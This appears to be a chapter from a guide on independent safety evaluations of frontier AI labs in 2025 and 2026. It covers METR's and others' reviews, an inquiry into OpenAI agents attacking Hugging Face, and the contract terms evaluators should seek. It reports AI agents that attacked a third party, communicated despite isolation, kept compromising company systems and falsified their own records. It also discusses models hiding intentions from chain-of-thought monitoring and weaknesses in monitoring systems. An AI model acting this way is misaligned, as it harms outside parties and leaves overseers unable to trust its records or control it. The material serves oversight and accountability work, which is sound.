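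### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Labs had resumed sharing unreleased models with METR by 2025. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. METR said this condition applied to nothing else on its website at the time.

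That summer, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, and the company asked METR to judge whether the argument was sound.

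METR had about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October, to review Anthropic's sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small group of its staff read unredacted drafts, an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from earlier tests. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one.

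METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them while still acting on them, so its written reasoning becomes poor evidence that it is safe. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR didn't need access to the model for this, but it did need Anthropic to be willing to check.

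METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training from one model to the next. METR has said its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

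Anthropic checked METR's review of its report before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR was free to comment on the redactions in Anthropic's report. It found them reasonable, and Anthropic followed its advice to describe some of the missing material in general terms. METR had raised six significant objections and 17 minor ones to an earlier draft of the report. The published review has three significant objections and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk was low.

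Anthropic has since repeated the exercise several times. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again saw the unredacted text, and it published separate reviews of the February and March drafts. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section on AI systems that automate research. Each pair comes with a description of what changed, so readers can follow the exchange more closely than they could in 2025. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, from October and November 2026.

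### Four companies in one exercise

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on what non-public information METR could disclose, and then wrote a single public report. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

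The companies involved had no right to approve METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments. The report describes this as more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

However, the companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another one did. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the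 companies. It made these concessions partly to stay on good terms with them.

The concessions were probably worth making for a first attempt, because no single company could have described all four. But they make the report less useful for finding out which company is the most careless. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

METR did not keep the right to publish without approval when it next tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to the questionnaire from the four-company exercise, which was much better access than METR had to GPT-4. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the report. METR (2026) wrote that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review had not led METR to change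 any conclusions or soften its tone. OpenAI could still legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight, much as it had with GPT-4.

Informal understandings of this kind have held so far, but they haven't faced a hard test. METR didn't think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models or could fully automate AI research, so nobody knows what OpenAI's lawyers would have done with a report that said the model was too dangerous to release.

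### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Early in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, after someone at Anthropic suggested it. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood.

The evaluators could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the evaluators worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, and OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using. The evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, so they assessed only the version that existed when they arrived.

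OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, released on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers about the redactions. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said they had never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. They also said they expected more openness in future.

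A detailed account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them, which is a good reason to keep much of a report like this private. It doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say where OpenAI had removed something. The pilot was useful to OpenAI, but outsiders learned little from it about whether to trust the company's monitoring now.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

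While that pilot was under way, OpenAI let in a second group to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry, which was planned for two days on site and took six. Wijk and Cotra worked at METR, and Greenblatt was by then Redwood's chief scientist. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

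The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started at 6:30 that evening. At first they had about 80 transcripts of the agents' activity and a partial copy of the agents' messages. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a much fuller set of messages, but the messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, sent on 1 August, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

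Two days later, the team sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the data would take much more time, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data they already had. On that visit, they discovered that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%.

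OpenAI then assembled a much larger set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators received the set when they returned on 15 and 16 August, and could now confirm that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They would have missed this and most of the evidence if the inquiry had ended after two days as planned.

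OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice during what they called an unusually busy period. It also mattered that the investigators kept stating in their drafts exactly what was missing. OpenAI arranged the third visit to address a gap described in the second draft. If the investigators had quietly worked around that gap, they might never have got the data.

Other limits stayed in place throughout. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded its agents' unauthorised communication during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in a proposal that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI added one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions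 did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the investigators could explain what the agents did but not assess whether the company should have prevented it.

They also couldn't use the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So nobody in the inquiry could rerun the model under different conditions to see what made it misbehave.

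Most of the transcripts were far too long to read in the time available, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use and raised its usual rate limits. But most of the remaining agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically accepting the agents' side, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Another company's model might have been safer, though sharing such sensitive transcripts with it would presumably have been hard to arrange.

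OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased many of the more than 100 passages in their private report. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after several rounds of feedback from OpenAI. This gave the company more influence over the text than METR had described in its review of Anthropic's report or its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, and the investigators say they stand by it.

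The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The investigators hadn't seen that account, though it drew on their work. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest documented assessment of a single company, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR called its access to internal data unprecedented. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

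Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the published report isn't transparent about its evidence and that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they ideally should. That is a lot to ask of readers, because METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the data and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

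Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

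The argument is reasonable, and METR had accepted a similar one in 2025, when the redactions were small. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to withhold the same details, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The company could publish less sensitive evidence without revealing much, and McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### What became easier and what didn't

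Outside teams' access has improved the most. In 2023, METR couldn't get the final version of GPT-4. By 2026 it was testing final versions and unreleased internal models and reading their raw reasoning. Its staff had also examined internal code. The labs have become more used to the work, and METR can reuse its questionnaires.

Labs have begun giving outside teams more time, but mainly for work that isn't tied to a release or an emergency. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 lasted ten or eleven weeks. Outsiders who test a model just before release still work to the company's timetable, as SecureBio found with OpenAI's Astra model. Short notice is particularly hard on small teams, because they can't keep skilled people idle in case a lab calls.

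Data still tends to arrive late, often through no one's fault. Before the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI had no complete set of the relevant transcripts ready to hand over, and its own investigation was still going on. Outsiders can't easily tell a disorganised lab from an obstructive one. The investigators therefore measured how much of the activity their data covered by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. Other teams could do the same whenever a lab chooses which data they get.

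Outsiders also need a lot of help from the lab's staff, who have their own work to do. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth to nine researchers, who were also busy with the incident. METR's 2025 review had so few interviews that one person's account had to serve as a check on the company's answers. A team can also lose the person it relies on, as METR did when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak. People on outside teams change jobs too, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its own staff.

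Security rules have become stricter as access has deepened. Labs fear that an evaluator who has seen one company's secrets will take them to a rival, perhaps just by changing jobs. Supervised visits and company devices reduce that risk, but they slow the work. After their first visit, the Hugging Face investigators had to wait until the next morning for OpenAI to send them their half-written draft.

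METR also restricts how information is shared among its own staff. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved may know which company's model they are testing, which they refer to by a code name (METR, 2026). These rules help METR keep the labs' trust, but a researcher with a puzzling result may not be able to ask the colleague who knows most about it. During the 2025 review, METR had to wait before it could share Anthropic's material with the rest of its core staff. This would be less of a problem for a team of three or four people, though they would have fewer colleagues to ask.

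An outside team's control over publication seems to depend more on the company and the project than on the year. METR had no right to publish anything about GPT-4 in 2023. In the spring of 2026 it published a report on four companies without needing their approval. But by June it needed OpenAI's approval again, and in October it couldn't point out OpenAI's redactions.

Deeper access may have made this problem worse, because a team that studies how a company trains its models will base its conclusions on the information the company most wants to protect. Those conclusions can be better founded but harder for anyone else to check.

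Labs also still decide whether to invite outsiders and what they may investigate. They don't exclude every awkward subject, since Anthropic has let METR challenge its arguments about risk and OpenAI has let outsiders look for weaknesses in its monitoring. But in the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's own conduct was off limits, and the investigators could not insist on including it. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The agreements that labs and evaluators signed in October and November 2026 settle some of these matters in advance, but the labs signed those voluntarily too.

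## Terms to settle before working with a lab

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with several outside teams about working in their offices. The teams and the companies published many of the resulting terms, which give a newcomer a good idea of what to ask for and what labs resist. It is best to ask before signing, because once the work has started, the lab has the data and the team can't recover the money and months it has spent.

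### How the autumn 2026 terms took shape

In September, Dario Amodei committed to letting evaluators publish freely. Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It then listed four areas it wanted them to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that a lab should have time to fix a problem before evaluators publish it.

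Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express, said the companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they learned to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

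Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood couldn't independently tell readers about redactions in their October summary of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

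By October, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed the evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. According to CNA, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also said that evaluators who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, that includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

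Neither document binds a lab, but a small team can point to them as terms that hundreds of researchers support, instead of appearing to make awkward demands of its own. A team can also publish its standard terms before it negotiates. SecureBio, for example, publishes the principles it applies to every model assessment. They expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### Anthropic's three tiers

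Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after METR's proposal, describes three tiers of access that the company is developing. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and they need its approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. The third gives them employee-like access and similar publication rights.

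METR, which has six staff at Anthropic, is the only organisation in the top tier. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share details that really matter to an assessment, after an internal check.

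SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. When it finishes, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights.

Anthropic says it starts newer partners with less so that it can check whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. That is reasonable, but SecureBio had already tested several models before their release, so even an experienced organisation may have to start in the first tier. Anthropic alone decides who moves to the second. A first-tier evaluator with a harsh finding can't know whether publishing it, or even asking to, will prevent that move. A team that accepts the first tier should ask for written criteria for reaching the second and a date for Anthropic's decision.

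Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest project with a stated length, in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

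Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will check OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

Goodfire, which makes tools for interpreting models, will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models as they train. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That makes it a poor model for an independent evaluation, but a good one for a team that wants a lab to use a tool it has built.

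The table compares these four agreements with Anthropic's two.

| Agreement | Length | What the team examines | Talking to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | One review | One chapter of the August risk report | As Anthropic allows | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Part of a permanent programme | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
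| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models subvert controls and whether anyone could tell | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Not in OpenAI's list of what METR can access | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | After redactions, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
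| Goodfire at OpenAI | A pilot, with findings published as it goes on | Activity inside models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings made public |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and critics quickly pointed out that none of the four agreements provides it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations got access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to interview staff. Mowshowitz notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

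The safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October agreed. Mikita Balesni described seeing outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues, none of whom had a good answer, why this was necessary when Altman had already made the promise. Tomek Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says it gives each team what its evaluation needs. It plans to follow the Transluce pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results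 influence decisions to release models. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't done what Altman said it would. Starting with a short pilot makes sense, because a company that has never hosted evaluators will have trouble finding the right data and people for them. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Anthropic, which also had no standards to follow when it let METR in a month earlier.

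### Scope and who may change it

A lab wants a narrow question so that its staff can prepare the right data and the outside team doesn't see unrelated secrets. But the team needs room to follow the evidence, since the most important finding may be one nobody expected when they wrote the contract.

METR's new agreement with OpenAI is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI's control over the overall scope remains a problem. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is smaller than that of METR's October proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also wanted to study incidents inside the company.

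The contract should say that neither side can narrow the scope alone after work begins, and that the team can propose additions at any time. If the lab refuses an addition, the team should be free to publish the question it wasn't allowed to ask. Readers can then see that a report on one training run gives little information about the company's other models.

### Models, data and documents

The contract should specify the exact versions of each model, and whether the team gets the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards. A term like "access to our latest models" lets the lab supply whichever version is easiest. The contract should be equally specific about documents. Transluce's agreement covers selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

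A lab can't list everything in advance, and it won't want to promise material that turns out to be sensitive. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The last reason could cover almost anything about how the company trains its models. A team should at least get a written reason for each refusal and the offer of a substitute, such as a summary statistic or an employee who runs the team's query while the team watches.

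Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a simpler arrangement that other teams could copy. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This doesn't require OpenAI to reveal any secrets, but gives it a reason not to refuse requests casually.

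Labs also want to vet the people who come in. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A team should make sure that the lab can reject people only on these grounds and has to state which one applies. Otherwise the lab could reject someone for having criticised it.

### Conversations with staff

Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. For example, an employee may know that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, even if no document mentions it. A lab worries that employees will reveal more than the project requires, or repeat office rumours that end up in a public report.

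OpenAI's terms for Apollo deal with both worries, but they considerably limit what Apollo can learn and publish. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a story that would embarrass OpenAI is unlikely to tell it. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the list. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

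The attestation rule is better than it first appears, because it gives the company a chance to correct mistakes and lets readers know when the company has stayed silent. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. A better rule would list the topics that are off limits and let the team talk privately to anyone about the rest, as METR proposed. Anthropic's instructions to its staff are close to this.

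Whatever the rule is, the lab should tell its employees about it in writing and promise not to punish anyone who follows it. This is more urgent because OpenAI fired Korbak, who was METR's contact at the company. The fired researchers' letter asked OpenAI to act on open discussion and safety audits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI said it strongly supported those requests, so a team negotiating with the company now could reasonably ask it to put that support in the contract.

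### Duration

A lab prefers a short visit with a fixed end, because hosting evaluators takes its researchers' time and a model's release may be on hold. But the evaluators need enough time to repeat tests that go wrong. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so they include Christmas and New Year, when many of the people it needs will probably be away.

When the team's working period starts matters more than how long it is. If a team has 20 working days and the lab takes eight of them to deliver the data, the team has lost 40% of its time. The contract can say that the period starts only when the team has confirmed that the agreed material has arrived and works, and that it pauses during long outages. It can also set aside a few days, some weeks later, for the team to check whether the lab's fixes work. A lab should be willing to agree to this check, since otherwise the team would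 have to report that nobody outside the company has tested the fixes.

### Publication and redaction

Labs have good reasons to read a report before it is published: they can correct errors, remove secrets and fix security flaws that criminals might exploit. But the team needs to ensure that the lab can't use this review to block publication, either openly or through endless requests for changes.

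METR's agreement with Anthropic has the strongest terms of the autumn agreements, because they agreed in advance on the narrow categories of information Anthropic can redact, and METR can object publicly without revealing what is missing. Anthropic had more influence over METR's summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

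OpenAI's terms for Apollo let the company ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, a right it calls "meta-transparency". This is useful, but if the company removes the main support for a claim, readers still have to take the claim on trust.

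Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. Other teams should try to avoid this restriction. OpenAI may not want competitors to know about an unreleased model, but a lab's internal models are often its most capable, and its own agents may already be using them. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will see it. A better compromise would delay the results until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever comes first. The lab could also let the team publish the results without naming the model, as METR's report on four companies did by leaving out identifying details.

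A redaction clause should cover four practical points:

- Which categories of information the lab may remove. "Confidential information" is too broad, because everything that the team learns inside the company may count as confidential.
- How long the lab has to respond, and that the team may publish if the deadline passes without an answer. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, which is a sensible upper limit for findings that criminals could use. Other findings shouldn't need more than a week or two.
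- How the report shows that something is missing. It could mark each gap, or state the number of redactions and the type of information removed.
- Who settles disagreements. Transluce can take them from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the board committee, and it can also go to the committee directly.

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. A team that does this from its first draft will find it much easier to explain later what readers have lost because of a redaction.

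### Payment

A lab that pays for an evaluation will want work it can use. An outside team needs money for salaries, but it has to keep the hope of another contract from affecting its findings.

Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI is providing computing power, devices and a workspace. METR was also unpaid for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A small team without large donors may have to charge. If so, it should ask for a fixed fee, with most of it due before the lab sees the findings. No part of the fee should depend on whether the lab likes the report or when it releases the model. The team should publish the fee and the estimated value of any free computing.

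Other business ties matter too, which is why critics object to Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have a joint business group, so a damaging report by Faculty could harm Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is paying for this work, although it says evaluators should not depend on it financially.

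Anthropic hopes that public or shared money will eventually pay for evaluations. It says that standards for access, reporting and payment aren't settled yet, and that it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. These replies address who should pay, but not the joint business, which would still be a conflict of interest if a government paid Faculty's whole fee. Faculty may do excellent technical work for Anthropic, but its reports would be more credible if a team without that relationship checked them.

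### Tools and test questions

An outside team usually arrives with its own software and improves it during the project. Transluce, for example, makes Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents' behaviour, and OpenAI will let Transluce use some of OpenAI's tools and tests during the pilot. The lab will want to keep using whatever the team builds, and it won't want the team to take away code that reveals how the lab's systems work. If the contract gives the lab ownership of everything created on its premises, the team could lose the right to use its own product elsewhere.

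The contract should list what the team brings to the project. The team keeps this and any general improvements to it, and gives the lab a free licence to use both internally. The lab keeps any code that contains its secrets. To avoid arguments at the end, the team can put anything specific to the lab in separate files from the first day.

Test questions need separate terms, because if a lab can read them, they might accidentally end up in a model's training data. But the lab may need to read them to check for misuse, and it can't investigate a surprising result without knowing what the team asked.

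Some groups have found technical ways around this. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The calculation took just over a minute. In another case, staff at Google DeepMind wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The industry group MLCommons keeps reserve questions for its AILuminate benchmark to replace any that leak.

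A small team may not be able to set up secure computation, but it can ask the lab not to store its questions or train on them, and to limit who can read the logs. It can share a sample of questions so that the lab can reproduce the method, and hold back the rest. If, a few months later, a model does much better on the shared questions than on the hidden ones, that suggests the shared questions leaked.

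Evaluators also need privacy for their own discussions. If an embedded team works on a lab's devices, the lab may be able to read the team's first doubts and half-formed accusations. Employees might also hesitate to talk if the lab can read the interview notes. The lab needs to monitor its devices for security, so the contract could limit searches of the team's files to suspected breaches and require the lab to tell the team's director about each search. The team can keep notes that contain no company secrets on its own computers.

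### Working with rival labs

Reuters reported that labs and evaluators discussed two ways to keep secrets from reaching competitors. Lab employees could watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators could be barred from being embedded at two labs at once. OpenAI's protocols now include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods.

The team needs to work with several labs. It can't compare companies if it knows only one, and it becomes dependent on that company if it can't accept other projects. Any restriction on other projects should therefore apply to the individuals who saw the lab's secrets, not the whole organisation. Anthropic and METR have done something similar by separating the METR team embedded at Anthropic from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. According to METR's *How we protect confidential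 information* (2026), limiting who knows what also reduces the harm a disloyal employee could do.

This is much harder for a small organisation. Even at METR, six people are more than 12% of the full-time staff. If four labs each took six people and barred them from working with rivals, the restrictions would cover about half of METR's staff. A team of five might have to close its other projects after a single agreement. Such a team should insist on a short cooling-off period, perhaps three months, that covers only work on the same subject at a rival lab. It should also refuse any rule that stops it from testing rivals' public models, since that testing requires no confidential information.

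A lab could supervise the team closely instead of barring it from other work. But employees will be more cautious in interviews if an observer sits in, so the contract should at least allow the team to interview them without one.

### If the lab withdraws access

The lab has to be able to cut off access immediately if an evaluator's account is stolen or someone leaks a secret. The team needs to know that the lab won't do so because it dislikes the team's findings. Readers also need to hear about any withdrawal. METR's exercise with four companies didn't guarantee that they would.

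A fair clause treats pausing access differently from ending the project. The lab can pause access at once for a security reason, but it has to give the reason in writing and restore access within a set number of days unless it finds a serious breach. To end the project for any other reason, it would have to give notice, perhaps two weeks, and let the team finish the tests under way. The publication terms should still apply if the project ends early, so the team can report what it had found. The team should also be able to announce that the project ended early, who ended it and what remained undone.

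The team also needs the right to withdraw if the lab stops supplying the agreed data, and to explain why within the normal rules on confidential information. This gives the lab more reason to fix the problem before the team leaves.

### When to walk away

Most of these terms are negotiable, and a team can often accept a bad one if it makes a more modest claim. If it can't interview staff, it can still report on the model. If it gets only one week, it can call the work a quick check. Even a lab's right to approve the report needn't rule out a first project, as long as readers know about it. METR accepted that condition for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and told readers how the condition limited the report.

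A team should turn down a project if the lab won't let it describe the terms publicly. The team needs to be able to say that the project took place, what it could and couldn't examine, who paid, whether the lab approved the text and whether the lab removed anything important. Without this right, the team can't correct people who assume it has audited the company, as many did with METR in 2023, and the lab could use the team's name for safety-washing.

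A payment or promise of future access that depends on the findings is also a reason to refuse. Disclosing it doesn't fix the problem, because readers couldn't tell how much the incentive had changed the report. A ban on criticising the company is another reason to refuse, because it could stop the team from discussing things it learns from public sources years later.

The team should also refuse if the lab won't let it raise an urgent danger with anyone outside the management responsible for that danger. A board committee, as in Transluce's agreement, may be enough for most problems. For an immediate threat to the public, the team should be able to go to a government agency that can handle secrets. Otherwise, if the team found that a model was about to help someone cause serious harm, it could have to choose between breaking its contract and staying silent.

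Finally, if a project depends on interviews with employees, the team should get the lab's written agreement to protect those employees before starting. Employees who speak honestly could lose their jobs, while the team can leave after a few weeks with its reputation intact. If the lab won't agree, the team should study something that doesn't need interviews or take the project elsewhere.

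## Making findings credible

A good contract lets a team publish its findings, but readers still have to decide whether to believe them. Most readers first ask whether the team is independent, meaning that it has no stake in the answer. Credibility also depends on competence, the team's ability to get the answer right, and verifiability, the ability of other people to check it. A project can have any one of these without the other two.

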